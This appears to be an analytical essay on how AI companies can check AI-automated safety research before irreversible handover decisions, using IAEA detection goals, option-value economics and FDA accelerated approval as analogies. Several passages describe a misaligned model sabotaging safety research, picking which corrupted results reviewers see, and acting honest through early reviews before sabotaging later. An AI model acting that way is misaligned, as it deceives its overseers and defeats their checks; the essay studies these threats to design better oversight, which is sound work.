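Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. They need to find a diversion before the state can build a bomb. The agency therefore bases how quickly it aims to detect a diversion on the material's conversion time, which is how long it would take to turn that kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon.

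| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the basic goals, the agency pessimistically assumes that the state already has the facilities it needs, has tested the process, and has built every part of the bomb except the nuclear material. It may accept longer detection times if it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear materials or activities.

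The most useful idea for an AI company is to start with the decision deadline and work out how fast its checks must be. In the running example, keeping the tolerable rate at 1% requires L to be no more than T/6.5. The limit is 8 weeks for a decision after a year, 4 weeks after six months, and one week after 6.5 weeks. A company that can't meet the target knows in advance that its checks are too slow for its plans. It could also set shorter targets for the results closest to a dangerous decision, as the IAEA does for the nuclear material closest to a weapon.

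Detection has to be faster when the deadline is shorter. In 2023 the US defence official Colin Kahl told Congress that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018. Under an inspection schedule that gave ample warning in 2018, Iran could have finished the whole process between inspections in 2023.

The IAEA's goals are a compromise. A state with plutonium metal could make the parts of a weapon in 7 to 10 days, well within the one-month detection goal, but more frequent inspections would cost more money and disrupt the plants, much as checking disrupts research.

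The IAEA also has much firmer numbers. Physicists and engineers can estimate how long it takes to turn plutonium oxide into metal, and inspectors can weigh the material and count the fuel rods. Nobody can yet estimate how long a misaligned model would need, after taking over a company's safety research, to make the handover irreversible. An AI company could assume, as pessimistically as the IAEA does, that the model is ready to exploit the handover from the first day, but it would still have to guess how long the model would need.

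## Waiting, checking selectively and deciding in steps

AI companies have to make a compromise like the IAEA's. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that checking all the agents' work slows research down, but not checking it gives the agents power.

Cotra suggests that a company could show which side of the dilemma it is on by reporting the fraction of its code changes that AI systems both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Human approval limits how fast research can go, so a rising fraction would show that the company was speeding up by trusting AI systems to approve the work.

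Between the two extremes, a company can pause to let the checks catch up, check only the results that matter most, or hand over a little power at a time.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the basic argument for waiting in the 1970s, for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. A government can preserve the land now and develop it later, but it can't undo development. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that preserving the land is worth more if the government may learn something useful in the meantime. Economists usually call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

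Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. Deploying the model gains 100 if it is safe and permanently loses 300 if it isn't. Deploying today is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

on average, so a company that had to decide today should deploy. But if a delay costing 10 would reveal whether the model is dangerous, the company could deploy only a safe one. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. The information accounts for 60 of that, because waiting without learning anything would be worth only 10.

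If the company could reverse its decision and withdraw a dangerous model after losing only 20, deploying today would be worth 76, and the delay would no longer be justified.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whether or not the development goes ahead. Replication fits this assumption well, since a team can rerun old experiments without deploying anything. But some problems appear only when people use a model, as OpenAI found when it tested its long-running model internally. Waiting would not reveal these problems, and a small trial might be the only way to find them.

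Economists have also argued about how widely the case for waiting applies. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case holds more widely than people had recognised, but fails when the decision maker is very reluctant to give up benefits now for later ones. A company that would run out of money if it delayed a launch is in roughly that position.

### How long to wait

A company that has decided to wait should first freeze its research, so that agents stop adding false results while the checks catch up. Let N be the number of catchable errors still standing at the freeze, v the cost of deciding while one of them stands, and c the cost of each week of delay. After w weeks, N·e^(−w/L) of the errors are left, so the total cost is

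N·v·e^(−w/L) + c·w.

Waiting another week makes sense as long as the errors it clears would have cost more than the week does. The two are equal when (N·v/L)·e^(−w/L) = c, which gives the best delay:

w = L·ln(N·v / (c·L)).

The compressed programme, which did a year's research in 6.5 weeks without faster checking, ended with about 37 standing errors. Of these, 32 were catchable and 5.2 were not. If each error costs 1 unit and each week of delay costs half a unit, the best delay is

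w = 8 × ln(32 / (0.5 × 8)) ≈ 16.6 weeks.

The first week of waiting clears almost four errors. By the end, another week clears only half an error, which is just enough to justify the wait. Four catchable errors remain, along with the 5.2 that would not be caught however long the wait, and the chance that a load-bearing error remains has fallen from 53% to about 17%.

The research and the delay together take about 23 weeks, less than half as long as the original year-long programme. They still leave fewer standing errors (9.2 instead of 12.4), because the original programme was producing results right up to the decision. Doing the research quickly and then pausing for checks can therefore work better than doing it slowly. This assumes that the checks keep their usual pace, with no backlog, after 5,200 results arrive in 6.5 weeks.

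The best delay is not very sensitive to v or c, which is fortunate because nobody knows either well. Doubling v adds only 5.5 weeks, and doubling c subtracts the same amount. If c, the loss from a week of delay, were 4 units or more, the company shouldn't wait at all. Faster checks help. If everything in the example but human judgement speeds up, the best delay is about seven weeks, and only 1.4 catchable errors remain. Very slow checks can remove the case for waiting. With 32 errors and an L of 64 weeks, the benefit of even the first week of delay would barely match c.

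Waiting helps much less against a saboteur that picks its targets. If the decision relies on half the corrupted results, it will rely, on average, on 2.6 of the 5.2 errors that existing checks can't catch. Even an endless delay would leave a 93% chance that the decision relied on at least one of these errors. To lower that chance, the company would have to use the time to invent new checks.

### When competitors keep going

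If a rival keeps working, each week of delay does more harm. Suppose each week adds a 1% chance that a less careful company deploys first, and that this would do as much harm as 50 standing errors. The expected loss from delay then doubles to 1 unit a week, and the best delay falls from 16.6 weeks to about 11. A company may also be unable to regain a lost lead. Waiting then closes off one choice while keeping another open, so the argument from option value no longer clearly favours waiting.

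Even a short delay can be worthwhile. Checks would clear about 18% of the catchable errors during a pause as long as OpenAI's 11-day one in September 2026, and about two-thirds within two months of a freeze.

Cotra would prefer a transition of ten years or more, which she imagines as including many "little pauses". She thinks raising AI capabilities gradually is safer than stopping for a decade and then making a jump. During the little pauses, companies would shift AI labour from making AI more capable to protective work such as alignment and biodefence. The share that goes to capabilities could be anywhere from all of it to none.

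A longer transition would leave fewer false results standing on decision day. If the running example's 5,200 results were spread over ten years instead of one, the standing-error formula gives 5.9 false results instead of 12.4. The gain is modest because most of the remaining errors are uncatchable with current checks. But ten years is also long enough to invent better checks. If they raised q from 0.9 to 0.98, only about 1.8 errors would stand. Better checks are probably the main benefit of a long transition, so its value depends largely on whether people work on them during that time.

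Cotra sees serious obstacles to slowing down. A company that slowed down alone could let the company behind it catch up. An agreement between companies to spend half their computing power on safety would probably face antitrust problems. A government could require the same split, but officials would have to decide what counts as safety research and check what each team was doing. Cotra doubts that regulators have the technical depth to do this yet.

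### Checking the results that matter most

In the running example, only 104 of the year's 5,200 results are load-bearing. One person could read them in about a month, spending 90 minutes on each. If the company corrected every catchable error in those 104 results before the decision, the chance that a load-bearing error remained would fall from 22% to 10%. Immediately correcting every catchable error in the whole programme would not lower that chance any further.

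This approach also helps against a saboteur that targets important results. If it has corrupted 26 of the 104, as in the earlier example, thoroughly checking 20 of the 104 would have a more than 99% chance of exposing at least one corrupted result. Checking 20 results chosen at random from the whole programme would have about a 17% chance.

A company doing this should save its most independent reviewers for the short list. These might be people who took no part in the research, or models from another developer, which are less likely to share the agents' blind spots. The company could also estimate q directly by planting known flaws in some of the results and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post, proposes such a blind test, though its author thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

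The drawback is that the other 98% of the results get little attention, and some may become important later. For example, an agent might choose next year's training method based on a minor experiment that nobody thought was worth repeating.

It can also be hard to tell which results the decision depends on. The company could ask of each result in turn whether the decision would change if that result were false, but this can miss a group of results that share one mistaken assumption, since the rest of the group would still support the decision. The company would have to list the assumptions too and test them directly. Bowkis and colleagues think it could borrow methods from engineers who write safety cases, such as Bayesian belief networks, which map how the probability of one claim depends on others.

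Besides selecting a few key papers, a company could shrink the evidence base through what Bowkis and colleagues call compactification. One agent writes a small number of new papers meant to capture the findings of the whole body of research. A second agent reads only these and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions earn a higher score, which developers could train agents to improve.

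Nobody has shown that compactification works, and Bowkis and colleagues present it as a topic for future research. The score rewards faithfulness to the original papers, so if those papers wrongly conclude that a model is honest, a good compactification will lead the second agent to the same wrong conclusion. People might still notice the mistake, because the compactification would be short enough to examine closely.

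Selective checking also depends on who chooses the results to check. Suppose the agent that corrupted 26 key results also makes that choice. It could leave out all 26 and give the reviewers the other 78. The reviewers would find nothing wrong, and the company would be more confident than before.

People could draw up the list instead, but they would need to know the research well enough to see what the decision depends on, and the company is automating the research partly because it has too few people who do. It might be better to get separate lists from several people and unrelated models, then look closely at any result that appears on only some of them. The company should also check some unlisted results. In the example with 26 omissions, thorough checks on 100 unlisted results would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one that was corrupted.

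### Handing over a little at a time

If nobody can be sure which results to trust, a company can at least limit how much depends on them. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers how to do this. Under full deference, AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions, and people could no longer contain them if they turned out to be misaligned.

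A company could go through many stages before full deference, trusting AI systems with some tasks while keeping tight control over others. If the systems were good at research but poor at strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later model could take over. Greenblatt expects this kind of task-by-task deference to become important well before full deference.

Greenblatt would hand over safety work to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are less likely to be scheming and are easier to oversee. Waiting for a more capable system could make the work faster, but Greenblatt thinks the extra speed would hardly matter. People would need at least a few months to work out how to make the handover safe. Compared with that delay, it makes little difference whether the AI systems then work 20 or 500 times as fast as people.

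The first systems wouldn't need to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes that if they are good enough, they will improve their own alignment and judgement and build even better successors. Given a good start and a small or moderate lead over rivals, such as one month, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, Greenblatt guesses. Greenblatt is unsure how easy it would be to reach a good enough starting point.

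Handing over research in smaller steps reduces how much a misaligned model produces before it is caught. Suppose a company's safety research yields 100 results a week, and the company gives a new model 5% of that work in the first quarter, 20% in the second, 50% in the third and all of it in the fourth. It reviews the model at the end of each quarter, and each review has an independent 50% chance of catching a misaligned one. By the time a review caught it or the year ended, a misaligned model would have produced about 520 results on average, compared with about 2,440 if the company had handed over everything on the first day. However, the smaller steps would also reduce an aligned model's output for the year from 5,200 results to 2,275.

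But the reviews would not be independent if the model was scheming. It could do honest work in the first three quarters and begin its sabotage in the fourth, once it had all the research. The early reviews would then have made the company more confident in it. Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, so his account doesn't resolve this. Deciding in steps therefore protects much better against honest mistakes and careless sabotage than against a patient saboteur.

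Testing a model before each step would also be difficult. Developers would have to judge how the model behaves on tasks they can't check, using tests much smaller than the work it will do. Greenblatt expects this to be "a huge mess" if they have only a few months and much easier if they have a few years. Rivals could force them to hurry, since a company that moves too slowly may face a more dangerous system built by someone else.

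Greenblatt also warns that a company might keep putting off handing over research because it sounds frightening, while still building ever more capable models. It would then take on the risks of those models without having gotten much safety work out of the earlier ones. Delaying the handover is useful only if the company also slows down its development of more capable models.

### Drugs approved before the final trial

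Medicine has decades of experience with provisional decisions. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as shrinking tumours. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients actually benefit. The comparison with AI safety research is fairly close, because safety researchers also have to rely on substitute measures.

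*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 approvals for cancer treatments granted between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 61% had become regular approvals, 19% had been withdrawn and 20% were still provisional. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) covers 161 American approvals based on trials with no comparison group. By August 2025, 44% had become regular approvals, 14% had been withdrawn and 42% were still unverified.

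Withdrawals used to take much longer. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, which covers all types of drug, reports a median time to withdrawal of 10.4 years for approvals granted from 1992 to 2001 and 9.7 years for the following decade. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that for cancer drugs the time fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years among approvals granted between 2013 and 2017. Some of these improvements may be smaller than they look, because the slowest withdrawals of recent drugs haven't happened yet.

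Many patients can receive a treatment before the FDA withdraws its approval. ESMO's *Patient Exposure to Anticancer Drugs Subsequently Withdrawn from the FDA Accelerated Approval* (2023) reports that, across five types of cancer, 26% of the treatments patients started while the accelerated approvals were in force later had their approval withdrawn for lack of benefit. Doctors used these treatments less after the negative trResults came out, but didn't stop until the approvals were withdrawn. A provisional decision can therefore be applied nearly as widely as a final one. An AI company that puts a model on probation would need to limit how much work it gives the model, as well as set a review date.

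The review also has to measure the outcome that matters. Oncology Nursing News' *Less than half of recently approved cancer drugs show a clinical benefit* covers 46 cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. Only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, but the FDA had given 29 regular approval. At least nine drugs therefore received regular approval without showing that they helped patients live longer or better. One reason is that the agency increasingly accepts another substitute measure as grounds for regular approval. A company would make the same mistake if it confirmed the result of one honesty benchmark with a similar benchmark.

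Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to shorten the delay before a withdrawal. Among the withdrawn cancer approvals that Tibau and colleagues studied, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the trial was already under way at approval and 7.3 years if it wasn't. This is only suggestive, because the groups are small and their ranges overlap. But Congress had a similar concern in 2022, when it let the FDA require trials to be under way before approval. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is "Underway"* reports that some trials had enrolled no patients more than a year after the drug's approval. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a trial generally counts as under way only if it has begun enrolling patients, has a reasonable completion date and is likely to finish on time (OncLive, 2025). An AI company could apply the same test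 to the checks it promises to do after a handover.

Some withdrawals apply to only one use. In September 2026, the FDA withdrew one approval for the lung cancer drug Zepzelca after a confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival. Doctors can still use it with another drug as maintenance treatment (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Similarly, a company could stop using a model for safety research but keep using it for less sensitive work.

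Other withdrawals turn into long disputes. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in February 2011. The FDA reports that the confirmatory trial, nearly four times as large as the original, found no reduction in preterm births and no improvement in babies' health. The drug still stayed on sale for years. Fortune (2023) reports that its maker, Covis Pharma, repeatedly tried to keep it on the market while running more studies. According to the FDA (2023), the approval ended in April 2023, six months after a public hearing.

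Makena's approval lasted 12 years partly because it stayed in force until the agency proved its case for ending it. An AI company could reverse this rule by having a model's permission to do safety research expire on a fixed date unless people who don't depend on its work agree to renew it. With a crunch time of about a year, the first expiry date would have to come within weeks or months. The company would also have to keep the previous model ready to take over, or it might renew the permission only because the research couldn't continue without the new one.
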